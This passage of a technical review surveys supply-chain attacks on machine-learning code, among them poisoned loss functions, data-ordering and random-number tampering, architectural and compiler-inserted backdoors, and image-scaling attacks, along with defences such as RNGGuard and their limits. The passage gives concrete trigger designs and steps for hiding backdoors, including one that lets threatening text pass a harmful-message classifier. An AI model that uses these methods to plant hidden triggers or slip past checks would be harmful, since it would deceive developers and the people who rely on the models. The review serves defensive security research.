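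The check relies on the attacker controlling only the loss code, since someone who controlled the whole framework could alter the comparison too. It may also miss an attack in libraries where the loss code itself runs the model. Malicious code there could overwrite a few pictures and labels in the batch before the normal pass, which would need no extra branch. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov wrote that they knew of no efficient way around the check, but they did not report testing this attack.

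### Whether a project's own tests would notice

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also looked at the automated tests in fairseq, transformers and fast.ai, which they describe as the three most popular PyTorch repositories on GitHub. These tests checked the shape of the loss but not its value. A shape test might confirm, for instance, that the loss is a single number, so the unaltered loss of 0.13 and the altered loss of 2.25 in the road-sign example would both pass. When they put their backdoor into a copy of Hugging Face's transformers library, the copy passed all the project's unit tests.

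It is uncertain whether this finding still holds. *Hidden Data Privacy Breaches in Federated Learning* (2024) repeats it for the same three projects but credits it to earlier research, so it adds no independent evidence. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026), the newest survey of tests, found light testing in most of the libraries it covered. But it looked at random-number code, so it does not show what projects now do about loss functions.

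Passing the tests is only part of what an attacker needs. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not submit their change to the real project, so it is unknown whether a maintainer would have accepted it. They say that a person who inspects the code can find the backdoor. The attacker also needs a way to present the trigger to the finished model wherever it is used.

The assumption that the victim will not read the code is easier to defend. *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Pattabiraman, 2024) cites a 2022 survey by Liu and colleagues in which more than 64% of participants, on average, admitted to using outside code without inspecting it.

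### Leaking the training set through the model

Chen and Pattabiraman altered training code so that an attacker could learn whether a particular picture was in the training set, which could be sensitive if, for example, the pictures are medical scans. The victim trains the model on a computer that cannot send data out, and the attacker can only submit pictures to the finished model and read its answers.

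The altered loss code computes a hash of each training picture, a number that serves as the picture's fingerprint. It uses the hash as the seed for a picture of random noise and trains the network on that as well. To check later whether a picture was in the training set, the attacker computes its hash, regenerates the noise and submits it to the model. If the model's prediction is unusually confident, the model was trained on that noise, so the original picture must have been in the training set.

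This first version found 52% of the training pictures on average while wrongly flagging one in 1,000 others, but it increased the model's test error by 16%. The noise disrupted the network's normalisation layers, which rescale numbers using averages over each batch. Chen and Pattabiraman therefore also changed the architecture, adding a separate normalisation layer for the noise. On five image datasets, including German road signs, the attack then found 99.99% of the training pictures on average at the same false-alarm rate. The standard test found 13% in clean models. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

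The standard privacy test would have given almost the same result for the altered model as for a clean one, because the test submits the original pictures and the leak is in the model's answers to the noise. Sealing off the computer does not prevent the leak either, since the model itself carries the information out. The attacker must control two parts of the code and already have an exact copy of any picture to be checked.

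### Changing the order of the training data

An attacker can also interfere with the randomness that training code relies on. A training program normally shuffles the pictures so that each batch is a fair sample of the set. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) asked what an attacker could do by changing only the order of the pictures.

The order of training pictures matters because each step starts where the last one ended. Suppose one picture pulls a weight towards 1, another pulls it towards −1, and each step covers half the remaining distance. Starting from 0, the first picture moves the weight to 0.5 and the second moves it to −0.25. In the opposite order, the weight ends at 0.25. Random shuffling averages out such differences over many steps, but an attacker who controls the order can make them add up.

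During the first epoch, or complete pass through the training data, the attacker's code trains a small substitute network on the same batches as the victim's model. It then ranks the data by the substitute's loss and delivers them in a harmful order, such as easiest to hardest. The code needs no access to the victim's model.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a ResNet18 network normally reached 90.5% accuracy on test pictures. Rearranging whole batches reduced this to between 78% and 80%. Sorting the individual pictures into new batches did far more damage. The network reached its best accuracy, between 26% and 31%, in the first epoch, while the attacker was still only observing, and after that it did little better than guessing.

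Rearranging whole batches did much damage only when the program used the same batches in every epoch. When it drew new batches each epoch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by at most 1.6 points. Sorting individual images still did severe damage even then, and the best accuracy in one configuration was 35%. A developer would notice accuracy that low, so this is sabotage rather than a hidden change.

The same paper describes a backdoor made from unaltered pictures with correct labels. The attacker computes the gradient that a batch of wrongly labelled pictures containing the trigger would produce. The code then examines 300 random batches of genuine pictures and trains on the one with the most similar gradient. For example, if the target gradient is (0.30, −0.50), a genuine batch with the gradient (0.28, −0.47) will move the weights in nearly the same way.

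Shumailov and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 network. The better of their two triggers was a flag-like pattern over the picture. With batches of 32 pictures, it produced the attacker's class 91% of the time if the attacker could compute the real model's loss, and 56% of the time with only a substitute network. These results varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 and 20 points. Ordinary data poisoning achieved 99.7%. The other trigger, nine white lines, worked only 34% and 18% of the time under the same two conditions, compared with the 11% expected by chance from a clean model. Both triggers altered about 30% of the picture, so both were conspicuous.

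The attack code could sit in the library's data-loading code, the operating system or even a disk. Running a second network there would add a heavy and perhaps noticeable load. An attacker who controls the loading code could also plant a more reliable backdoor by drawing the trigger on pictures as they load. Changing the order of the pictures makes most sense for an attacker who expects the developer to compare them with the originals.

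### Tampering with random numbers

The shuffling, the starting weights and several methods used during training all depend on a random-number generator, whose seed fixes every number it produces. Attackers have tampered with generators before, including the one in Juniper's network equipment, but they did it to break encryption.

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked a safety measurement instead of a model. Randomised smoothing over noisy copies of a picture can also certify a radius, which is how much the picture can change before the answer might change:

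R = (σ / 2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of noisy copies that get the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is 0.64. If the noise is altered so that the copies stay too close to the original picture, and p_A rises to 0.999 while p_B falls to 0.001, the radius becomes 1.55, although the classifier is no more robust.

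Replacing the bell curve with another distribution had a large effect but was fairly easy to detect. Dahiya and colleagues then changed one bit in every 64 produced by NumPy's default generator. NumPy uses separate bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, a sign and a position within the slice, so a small change to the bits can distort the shape of the noise. The change made the certified robustness wrong by a factor of up to 81, yet the altered generator still passed the randomness tests of the US standards agency NIST at their default settings. The attacker must be able to change code deep inside NumPy or substitute a tampered copy, but needs no knowledge of the model.

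*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an attack on dropout, a training method that sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's values to zero to stop the network from memorising its data. The altered code zeroes the expected share but selects the values deliberately instead of at random. A check of the layer's output would find the right number of zeros and correct scaling of the remaining values. A first, crude version reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.8% to 79.4%. The main aim was to make the model worse at one chosen class while keeping its overall accuracy within normal variation. The attacker has to alter the framework's dropout layer, which gives about as much access as altering the loss function.

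### The survey in *One RNG to Rule Them All*

Prabhu and colleagues examined the random-number generators in 13 frameworks and related libraries and found no common practice. PyTorch uses one generator on ordinary processors and another on graphics processors, and normally takes its seed from the operating system. On 32-bit Windows, according to the paper, it uses the time of day, which an attacker may be able to guess. JAX, a framework from Google, requires users to supply a seed. Prabhu and colleagues also report that Keras, a library that works on top of several frameworks, uses a fixed piece of text as its default seed.

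The researchers consider weak seeds most serious in differential privacy, a method that adds random noise during training to hide whether any one person's data were included. Anyone who can reproduce the noise can subtract it. Of the libraries in the survey, only Opacus and Diffprivlib offered cryptographic-quality random number generators for this noise, and Opacus left its secure option off by default because that option is slow.

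TensorFlow Federated, which trains a shared model across many users' devices, takes the seed for some of its privacy noise from the server's clock. If the clock counts in microseconds and an attacker knows the server's start time to within ten seconds, there are 10 million possible seeds, and a computer can try them all. Prabhu and colleagues describe this attack but do not report testing it. They told the developers about the weaknesses before publishing.

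Most of the libraries had tests to check that the same seed always gives the same random numbers, or that the numbers match known values. Very few had tests to check that the numbers follow the intended distribution. JAX Privacy had such tests for its noise, and TensorFlow had them for two distributions when used through Keras. PyTorch had a statistical test only for a module that, according to the paper, none of its machine-learning functions use.

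The paper sorts attacks by the part of the system they target and separates existing weaknesses from changes an attacker would have to introduce.

| Target | Existing weakness | Deliberate change | What the attacker can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the seed | Fixed, time-based or easily guessed seed | Control the seed | Accuracy, privacy, fairness |
| Dependency, such as NumPy | Weak seed or generator | Replace the seed or generator | All of these, plus backdoors and robustness |
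| Framework | Weak seed or generator | Replace the seed, the generator or the functions that use it | The same as for a dependency |

Exploiting an existing weakness requires the least access because the attacker does not have to alter anyone's code. Controlling the framework gives the attacker the most power, but Prabhu and colleagues consider such attacks easier to notice.

### What RNGGuard catches and costs

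Prabhu and colleagues also built a tool, RNGGuard, and tried it mainly on PyTorch. It first scans the library's source code for every function that depends on a short list of basic random functions. A developer then imports RNGGuard at the start of a program, which replaces those basic functions in memory. In static mode, RNGGuard supplies safe seeds and uses a cryptographic generator for privacy noise. In dynamic mode, it also takes samples of 100 numbers, tests whether they fit the expected distribution, and warns if they do not.

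The paper reports one trial of RNGGuard against an attack, in which the researchers altered a PyTorch function to draw starting weights evenly from a range instead of from a bell curve. RNGGuard detected the change from the code, because the function no longer called the right generator, and the weights also failed the statistical test. It then restored the correct behaviour. DeltaSiege, an existing tool for auditing differential privacy, did worse in a separate experiment, reporting about the same number of problems whether or not the generator was secure.

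The time RNGGuard adds depends on how much it tests. One epoch of ordinary training on CIFAR-10 took 15 seconds without it, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. For training with differential privacy, the time rose from 55 seconds to 571 with full testing. Running the tests alongside the training reduced this to 374 seconds. Doing that and testing only one sequence in ten reduced it to 108 seconds, about twice the original time.

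Catching a single obvious attack is weak evidence that RNGGuard would catch a careful one. The paper reports no trial against the one-bit change to NumPy or the dropout attack. RNGGuard warns when a result would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so about one test in 100 should fail even with properly random numbers. A long training run would produce many false warnings, and a developer could miss a real one among them. Testing the numbers also cannot reveal a data loader that ignores them and orders the pictures another way. RNGGuard runs inside the same program as the library it checks, so an attacker who controls the framework could probably switch it off.

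## Experiments that alter the model definition or the compiler

A poisoned loss function puts its backdoor in the model's weights, so a developer can remove it by discarding the weights and retraining with clean code. An attacker can avoid this by instead changing the file that defines the architecture, which acts before training, or the compiler, which acts after it.

### A backdoor in the architecture

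*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an architecture file copied from a public repository could carry a backdoor that works whatever weights training produces. Its backdoor uses only ordinary components, such as exponential functions and pooling, which replaces a small patch of numbers with their average, minimum or maximum.

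The researchers started with AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its first layers detect shapes, a pooling layer shrinks the result, and the last layers assign a class. They replaced the pooling layer with a version that also receives the original image through an extra connection. The attacker needs this connection because no one can predict how the trained layers before the pooling layer will change the trigger.

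The trigger is a checkerboard of three by three black and white pixels. For every patch of that size, the altered layer computes

A = average[(e^p − 1)¹⁰] × average[(e^(−p) − 1)¹⁰]

where p is the brightness of a pixel, from −1 for black to 1 for white. A white pixel counts as 224 in the first average and 0.01 in the second, and a black pixel does the opposite. A checkerboard with five white pixels and four black ones gives 124.6 × 99.7, or about 12,400. An all-white patch gives about 2, and a mid-grey one gives 0.

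The averages don't depend on where the pixels are in the patch, so a sharp edge with six white pixels on one side and three black ones on the other would score about 11,200. But the tenth power makes the score negligible for less extreme patterns. A checkerboard of light and dark grey, with p at 0.5 and −0.5, scores less than 0.001.

The layer adds A to the numbers it passes on. Suppose it passes on a single number, which after training is 1 for a stop sign and −1 for a speed-limit sign. The last layer multiplies this number by 0.8 to get the score for "stop" and by −0.3 to get the score for "speed limit", so the model classifies both signs correctly. With the trigger, A is 12,400, so the number becomes 12,401 for a stop sign and 12,399 for a speed-limit sign. The scores are then about 9,920 for "stop" and −3,720 for "speed limit" in both cases, so the model classifies both signs as "stop".

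The developer then discards the weights and trains again. This time the number happens to be −1 for a stop sign and 1 for a speed-limit sign, and the last layer's weights are −0.5 and 0.6. The classifier works as well as before. The trigger still pushes the number to about 12,400, which gives scores of −6,200 and 7,440, so the model classifies every sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign. Training never corrects this, because A is close to zero on ordinary pictures and has almost no effect on the loss. A weakness of the design is that the attacker can make the output independent of the picture but cannot choose which class the model gives.

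Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared their attack with two that store the backdoor in the weights: BadNets, which poisons the training data, and Handcrafted, which edits a trained network's weights directly. For each attack, the researchers trained 50 models on CIFAR-10 and kept the best one, as an attacker could. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10% accuracy.

| Attack | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy with the trigger |
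|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

All three attacks work if the victim uses the model without modifying it. When the researchers trained models on German road signs and then fine-tuned them on a smaller set of Belgian ones, the Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one epoch and the BadNets one faded gradually, but the architectural one remained.

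In the hardest test, the victim reset all the weights and trained the network to recognise 12 celebrities. The trigger then cut the architectural model's accuracy to about an eighth, no better than guessing. One such model labelled every face bearing the trigger as Will Smith. Resetting the weights necessarily erased the other two backdoors, which were stored in them. The architectural backdoor survived all 50 repetitions of this test, though it modestly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

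The researchers also tried to find backdoored architectures automatically by modifying a program that searches for good network designs. The backdoors it found were too weak to matter, and training removed them within a few epochs. The researchers concluded that a backdoor's signal needs a route from the input to the output that no trainable weight can block. They also warned that if the detector reacts too often to ordinary images, the network can learn to cancel it during training.

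### Choosing the trigger and the answer

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most of these limits by building logic gates out of ordinary arithmetic. A NAND gate takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and outputs 0 only if both are 1:

NAND(a, b) = sign((1 − a) + (1 − b))

The sign function turns any positive number into 1 and leaves 0 unchanged. For inputs 1 and 1 the sum is 0, so the gate outputs 0. For inputs 1 and 0 the sum is 1, so it outputs 1. Engineers can build any logical rule from NAND gates, so an attacker can test for any pattern of pixels without trainable weights.

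One of the paper's designs subtracts the highest score from every class's score, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. It then adds v × (1 − lowest new score) to the score of the attacker's class, where v is 1 if the gates detect the trigger and 0 if they do not. Suppose the attacker's class is "speed limit" and the classifier gives "stop" 2 and "speed limit" 0. The subtraction makes the scores 0 and −2. With the trigger, "speed limit" gains 3 and wins by 1 to 0. After retraining, the original scores might be 7 and −4. The subtraction makes them 0 and −11, "speed limit" gains 12, and it again wins by 1 to 0. This works for any weights because, when the trigger is present, the attacker's class always ends up with at least 1 and every other class with at most 0.

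Without the trigger, v is 0 and the added code changes nothing. Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without the backdoor from the same random seed and got bit-for-bit identical weights. An attacker can therefore also add the code to a network that someone else has already trained. Less exact detectors can lower accuracy, by up to 2.2 points in the researchers' tests on ResNet18.

The paper sorts such backdoors into 12 types, which differ in three ways. The detector can be built with fixed constants or from operations alone. Its signal can travel on a separate path, along the network's normal path, or move between the two. The attacker may or may not choose the final class. All 12 types worked every time on CIFAR-10, with no loss of ordinary accuracy. Ten needed between 6 and 22 extra lines of code. Eleven slowed predictions by 3.5% to 8%, while the other made predictions take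 about 115 times as long, which would be hard to miss.

Extra lines in an architecture file do not look suspicious in themselves, because legitimate definitions of the same model vary. Langford and colleagues point out that the ResNet18 definition on PyTorch's model hub differs from the original paper and from a popular community version. The logic gates do not appear when PyTorch lists a model's layers, because they are plain arithmetic between the layers. A defender also cannot find them by searching for one known formula, because there are many ways to build a gate. A random search found 1,067 exact ways to build a NAND gate from four operations, and 7,709 more that were nearly exact.

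Later designs let an attacker target other users of the same model. Servers often process several people's requests together in a batch to save time. *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025) describes architectures that pass information between those requests. According to Childress and colleagues, an attacker could use a request to read, overwrite or bias another user's result.

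### Whether developers recognise such code

Langford and colleagues tested this on 11 people from one university's computer science department. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate and five were doctoral students in fields related to machine learning. They read the code in a normal editor and could explore it freely.

In the first part, participants did not know about backdoors. They saw pairs of architectures, studied each for one minute and said which they preferred. In six of the pairs, one architecture had a backdoor, and participants chose it in 12 of 36 cases (33%). This rate is weak evidence of how backdoors affected their choices, because the two architectures in a pair were different networks. Nobody preferred a backdoored GoogLeNet to a clean VGG, while four out of five preferred a backdoored Swin Transformer to a clean MaxViT. Participants mostly attributed their choices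 to familiarity and simple code.

In the second part, the researchers asked participants to spend two minutes on an architecture and point out anything suspicious. Participants identified the backdoor's components in 37% of cases. They also tended to suspect harmless code that was complicated or unfamiliar. Language models were better than the participants at finding the backdoors.

The 37% is a rough figure. Langford and colleagues say the sample is too small for statistical inference, and they ran the sessions as conversations instead of using a fixed questionnaire. They designed the backdoors to be hard to spot, and two minutes is much less than a careful reviewer would take. But participants in the second part knew they were looking for something, while a developer who copies a file usually has no such warning. The survey by Childress and colleagues describes the participants as "professional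 reviewers", although nearly all were students.

*Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) gives a lower figure from a newer study, in which 14 participants saw clean and backdoored implementations of two models that work with pictures and text, Qwen3-VL and BLIP. Before any warning, 8 of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and 10 preferred the backdoored BLIP. After being warned of a possible backdoor, one participant found the one in Qwen3-VL and nobody found the one in BLIP. Here each pair held two versions of the same model, so the preferences are better evidence that the added code passed for normal code, though the sample is again very small.

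### Proposed defences for architectures

Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggested rejecting any architecture with a direct connection from the input to the output. This would stop their own design, but some of Langford's types don't need such a connection because they send the signal through the network's normal path. Another suggestion is to calculate the range of values that each component can produce. A component whose output always stays between the same constants may be a detector, since trained layers do not behave like that.

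Langford and colleagues discuss visual inspection, records of where an architecture came from, sandboxing and access controls as defences. The origin of the file is probably the easiest to check. A developer who compares a copied definition with the framework's own version would see the extra lines, though legitimate copies also differ from it.

Childress and colleagues add automatic inspection of the model's graph of operations, fuzzing (running the model on large numbers of unusual inputs), formal verification and pruning (removing suspicious branches). They report that pruning can disable a simple backdoor with a single path, but that backdoors spread over many layers often escape both pruning and graph inspection. Formal verification does not yet scale to large networks. Fuzzing works only if an input happens to contain the trigger, which is very unlikely when the trigger has many pixels.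 The standard test collections for backdoor detectors contain few architectural backdoors, so there is little evidence about how well any of these methods would work in practice.

### ImpNet: a backdoor added during compilation

A developer who avoids all these problems by writing their own architecture could still deploy a backdoored model. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) applied Thompson's idea of a malicious compiler to deep learning by modifying TVM, a widely used open-source compiler for neural networks.

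TVM works in stages. It first represents the model as a graph of operations, then turns each operation into loops and memory instructions, and finally produces machine code. ImpNet adds its operations to the graph just before the second stage. They check the input for a trigger and give a result v of 0 or 1, which the compiled model uses to choose between two answers:

output = (1 − v) × normal output + v × attacker's output

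The trigger is a pattern of repetition, defined by a secret list of 0s and 1s that the attacker fixes in advance. An input matches if it has the same value, A, at every position marked 1 and any value other than A at every position marked 0. For the list 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, the brightness values 87, 88, 87, 87, 88 would match, and so would 140, 141, 140, 140, 141. The attacker can pick a new A each time and place the pattern anywhere in the input.

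In images, the pattern covers a low-contrast area of 10 by 10 pixels. Clifford and colleagues set A to the area's average colour and changed some values by a single step, a change nobody can see. With three colour values per pixel, the secret list has 300 entries. That gives 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible lists, too many for a defender to guess the right one even if they know the method.

In text, A can be the word "and", with the secret in the number of words between one "and" and the next. The researchers used this on a classifier that flags harmful messages, so that a threat with correctly spaced "and"s passed as harmless. The pattern has seven gaps of up to nine words each, so they estimated that someone guessing it would face 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possibilities. The sequence does not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, but a determined defender could try all the possibilities. For text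 that they did not want to reword, the researchers used a blank braille character, which looks like a space but which the model reads as an unknown word.

The attack worked every time on both image and text models, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. These results follow from the design, because the compiler adds an explicit rule and the model does not have to learn anything. Delivering the trigger is harder for the attacker. Changes of one brightness step would not survive being photographed, and Clifford and colleagues accept that JPEG compression or random noise could disable this version. They suggest that an error-correcting code or a pattern spread across the whole picture might overcome this.

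### What would find ImpNet

The ImpNet backdoor does not exist until the compiler runs, so a developer cannot find it by inspecting the training data, the architecture or the weights. Testing the compiled model on ordinary inputs does not reveal it either. One existing method for checking compilers makes harmless changes to a model and confirms that its answers stay the same. This method would miss ImpNet, because the backdoor changes the answers only when the trigger is present.

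The extra operations are in the machine code. Clifford and colleagues compiled BERT, a language model, with their altered TVM and examined the result with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code back into readable code. The program's top-level structure had not changed. One function, originally 12,000 lines long, had grown by about 600 lines, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines. It called three new functions whose names described what they did, but an attacker who distributes a compiled model can remove those names. The researchers thought only someone who already knew the exact attack could detect it.

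Examining the compiler is more promising. If the attacker has contributed a new optimisation to TVM's public source code, a reviewer could find it by reading the code line by line. Automatic code scanners would not help, because they look for errors such as unsafe memory use, and ImpNet's code has none. If the malicious code is only in the ready-made compiler that users download, Wheeler's double-compiling method could show that the program does not match its source. If a model arrives already compiled, the developer would have to obtain the original and recompile it with a trusted compiler.

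Clifford and colleagues also considered running every input twice, once with a little noise added, and comparing the two answers. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger would still work despite the noise. Compiling each layer separately would make it harder for an attacker to link the input directly to the output, but they describe a way around this. Their main recommendation is to keep verifiable records for every stage and to reject compiled models and closed compilers in safety-critical work. A digital signature is not enough, because it proves who released a model but not that their compiler was uncompromised.

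### Backdoors that an honest compiler switches on

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can backdoor a model without changing the compiler. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations affects the result. With three significant digits, (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down, but 1.00 + (0.004 + 0.004) gives 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. Deep-learning compilers merge and reorder operations, so a compiled model's outputs differ slightly from the original's.

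These differences are normally harmless. Chen and colleagues tested PyTorch's own compiler, TVM and ONNX Runtime on three image classifiers, using both a CPU and a GPU. On 100 test images per setting, the outputs always differed, but never by more than about one part in a million, and the predicted class never changed.

Their attack uses the tiny differences as a switch. The attacker trains a model and publishes it, and the victim downloads, tests and compiles it. The attacker prepares the model in three steps:

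1. Divide the network in two at its first activation layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Find a trigger patch that makes the first part produce larger numbers than any ordinary picture does.
2. Run marked pictures through the first part, both as it is and compiled. Choose a threshold between the two results and subtract it before the activation layer.
3. Train the second part to give the attacker's class when a number gets past the threshold, and the correct class otherwise.

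Suppose a marked picture gives 5.000001 in the original model and 5.000003 in the compiled one, and the attacker sets the threshold to 5.000002. In the original model, subtracting the threshold gives −0.000001, which the activation layer turns into zero, so the trigger has no effect. In the compiled model, the subtraction gives 0.000001, which passes through the activation layer, and the second part reacts to it.

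Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with each of the three compilers on both kinds of processor. For each classifier, the table gives the range of results across the six combinations of compiler and processor. The success rate is the share of marked pictures that the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

| Classifier and dataset | Success before compilation | Success after compilation | Accuracy of a clean model | Accuracy of the attacked model |
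|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 10.4–10.8% | 100% | 88.6% | 87.4–87.8% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 9.7–10.0% | 100% | 93.0% | 90.1–92.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 1.3–1.5% | 99.99–100% | 77.6% | 76.1–76.4% |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 1.0–1.1% | 99.9–100% | 73.3% | 72.5–73.0% |
| ResNet34, TinyImageNet | 0.6–1.9% | 99.9–100% | 67.1% | 65.5–66.6% |
| ResNeXt29, TinyImageNet | 0.6–1.1% | 96.6–100% | 65.7% | 63.5–63.8% |

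Before compilation, the trigger did at most slightly better than chance. Four backdoor detectors, including Neural Cleanse, gave the uncompiled models scores similar to those of clean models. The original and compiled versions agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary pictures. The attack lowered accuracy by up to three points, which a victim would probably not notice without a clean model for comparison. It also worked with two other compilers, NVIDIA's TensorRT and one based on MLIR. On text models, it worked in 99% of cases.

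The attacker has to know something about the victim's compiler. A model that Chen and colleagues prepared for one compiler and processor only sometimes worked with others. They could also restrict the attack deliberately. In one model, the attack had a success rate of 99.8% with PyTorch's compiler on a graphics processor and stayed near chance in the other five settings. A developer who checked that model with TVM would have found nothing wrong. An ordinary update that changes the order of operations could also switch such a backdoor on or off, though Chen and colleagues did not test different versions of a compiler.

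Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate in three classifiers from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, compared with 10%, 10% and 1% for clean models. Chen and colleagues consider this insufficient and point out that fine-tuning needs labelled data and computing power. Calculating with more digits also reduced the success rate. Current methods for verifying compilers look for logical errors, which do not include rounding differences. The detector tests covered only the uncompiled models. Running a detector on the compiled versions could be a simpler precaution, if the detector needs only inputs and answers.

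### Evidence from publicly shared models

Chen and colleagues also examined the 100 most downloaded image models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of trained models. They compiled each model with PyTorch's unmodified compiler and looked for patterns that changed the predicted class only after compilation. They found such patterns, which they call "natural triggers", in 31 of the models.

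Nobody planted these patterns; the researchers found them by searching for pictures on which the model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a rounding difference could reverse their order. They then replaced the less important pixels with random values as long as the class still changed at least 80% of the time. The remaining patterns were large. In one model, the search could discard 25,373 pixels, about half of a picture of the common size of 224 by 224. Such a pattern swaps two classes that the model scored almost equally, so an attacker would gain much less from it than from a planted backdoor. The result shows that compilation can change individual answers of popular models, but it is not evidence that anyone has tampered with them.

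In their survey, Childress and colleagues go further and write that real-world evidence of architectural backdoors "now exists". They rely mainly on Guardian, a scanner from the security company Protect AI, which examined 4.47 million versions of models on Hugging Face and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That total covers every kind of problem the scanner looks for, including code hidden in saved models, so it is not a count of architectural backdoors. They name one model file, SoccerTwos, that Guardian flagged for a suspected architectural backdoor. They acknowledge that no public analysis has shown that the suspicious branches in such files can be activated, and they class them as suspicious rather than confirmed.

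The evidence for tampered compilers or export tools is weaker still. The survey states that forensic scans "confirm" that clean architectures acquired dormant branches when tampered tools saved them, but the sentence names no affected model, tool or trigger. A scan of a finished file can reveal a strange branch without showing which program added it. The survey also lists backdoored models from TrojAI as real-world incidents, but TrojAI is a US government benchmark for testing detectors. The survey's other examples of backdoors added after training, ImpNet and HiddenLayer's *ShadowLogic*, are demonstrations by researchers.

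## Experiments that alter image processing and prediction through a dependency

A sound model can still give wrong answers if other code changes its input, weights or output. The function that shrinks a photograph can give the network a different picture from the one a person sees, even if nobody has tampered with the library. Other packages in the same program can replace the function that makes predictions, and malicious software elsewhere on the computer can overwrite the weights in memory.

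### How one picture can hide in another

Suppose a classifier takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels and receives one of 1196 by 1196. The resizing function must reduce each block of 4 by 4 pixels to one pixel. Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, copies one of the 16 pixels and ignores the rest. Area averaging takes the mean of all 16.

Suppose every pixel in a 16-pixel block has a brightness of 200, and an attacker wants the corresponding pixel in the small picture to have a brightness of 40. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker changes only the pixel that the function copies, setting it to 40, and the block still looks bright to a person. With area averaging, the same change gives (15 × 200 + 40) / 16 = 190. To bring the average down to 40, the attacker would have to darken at least 13 of the 16 pixels, which would be easy to see. Over the whole picture, nearest-neighbour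 scaling reads 89,401 of 1,430,416 pixels, and an attacker who sets those controls everything the network receives.

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2017) described this as a downscaling attack and set three conditions for it. The large picture must shrink to the attacker's target, it must look meaningful to people, and the two pictures must have different meanings. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack. If S is the picture people should see, T is the target and Δ is the change to S, the attacker's program looks for

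the smallest ‖Δ‖² such that every pixel of scale(S + Δ) is within ε of T

where ε is a small tolerance. Each pixel of the small picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the large one, so standard optimisation software can solve this, one column of pixels at a time.

The attacker must know the scaling method and the final size, but needs no information about the model or its training data. An adversarial example, by contrast, is a picture with small changes calculated to exploit a classifier's weaknesses. A scaling attack would work even against a perfect classifier, because the scaled picture it receives shows something different from the original.

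### Which libraries and services were vulnerable

Xiao and colleagues tested Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch and found that nearly all of their default image-scaling methods were vulnerable. In one demonstration, a picture that looked like a sheep became a picture of a wolf when scaled down.

The researchers also attacked commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent without knowing how those services resized pictures. To find out, they made test pictures that each contained four hidden images, of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat. Each hidden image appeared only at one size and with one scaling method, so the service's answer revealed its settings. They needed 150 test pictures and a few minutes to cover 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods.

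The researchers then hid a sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one as a sheep or a goat. Azure tagged more than 60% of them "sheep" with confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began fixing it, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why some methods are vulnerable. Two numbers matter. The scaling ratio β is the old width divided by the new one, here 1196 / 299 = 4. The kernel width σ is the number of neighbouring pixels, in each direction, that the function combines into one. For a square picture, the share of pixels that affect the result is at most

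(σ / β)²

or 100% if σ is as large as β. The attacker cannot usually change σ, but can increase β by sending a larger picture. The table applies the formula to the kernel widths that Quiring and colleagues found in the source code of OpenCV 4.1, TensorFlow 1.14 and Pillow 6.0.

| Scaling method | Kernel width | Largest share read, 1196 → 299 pixels | Largest share read, 2990 → 299 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
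| Nearest-neighbour, all three libraries | 1 | 6.25% | 1% |
| Bilinear, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 2 | 25% | 4% |
| Bicubic, OpenCV and TensorFlow | 4 | 100% | 16% |
| Bilinear, Pillow | 2β | 100% | 100% |
| Bicubic, Pillow | 4β | 100% | 100% |
| Area averaging, all three libraries | β | 100% | 100% |

Pillow widens its kernel as the picture gets larger, so its bilinear and bicubic scaling never skip a pixel. In a study with 36 people, participants always noticed hidden pictures prepared for these two methods. They missed most of the pictures prepared for OpenCV and TensorFlow once the scaling ratio passed 5.

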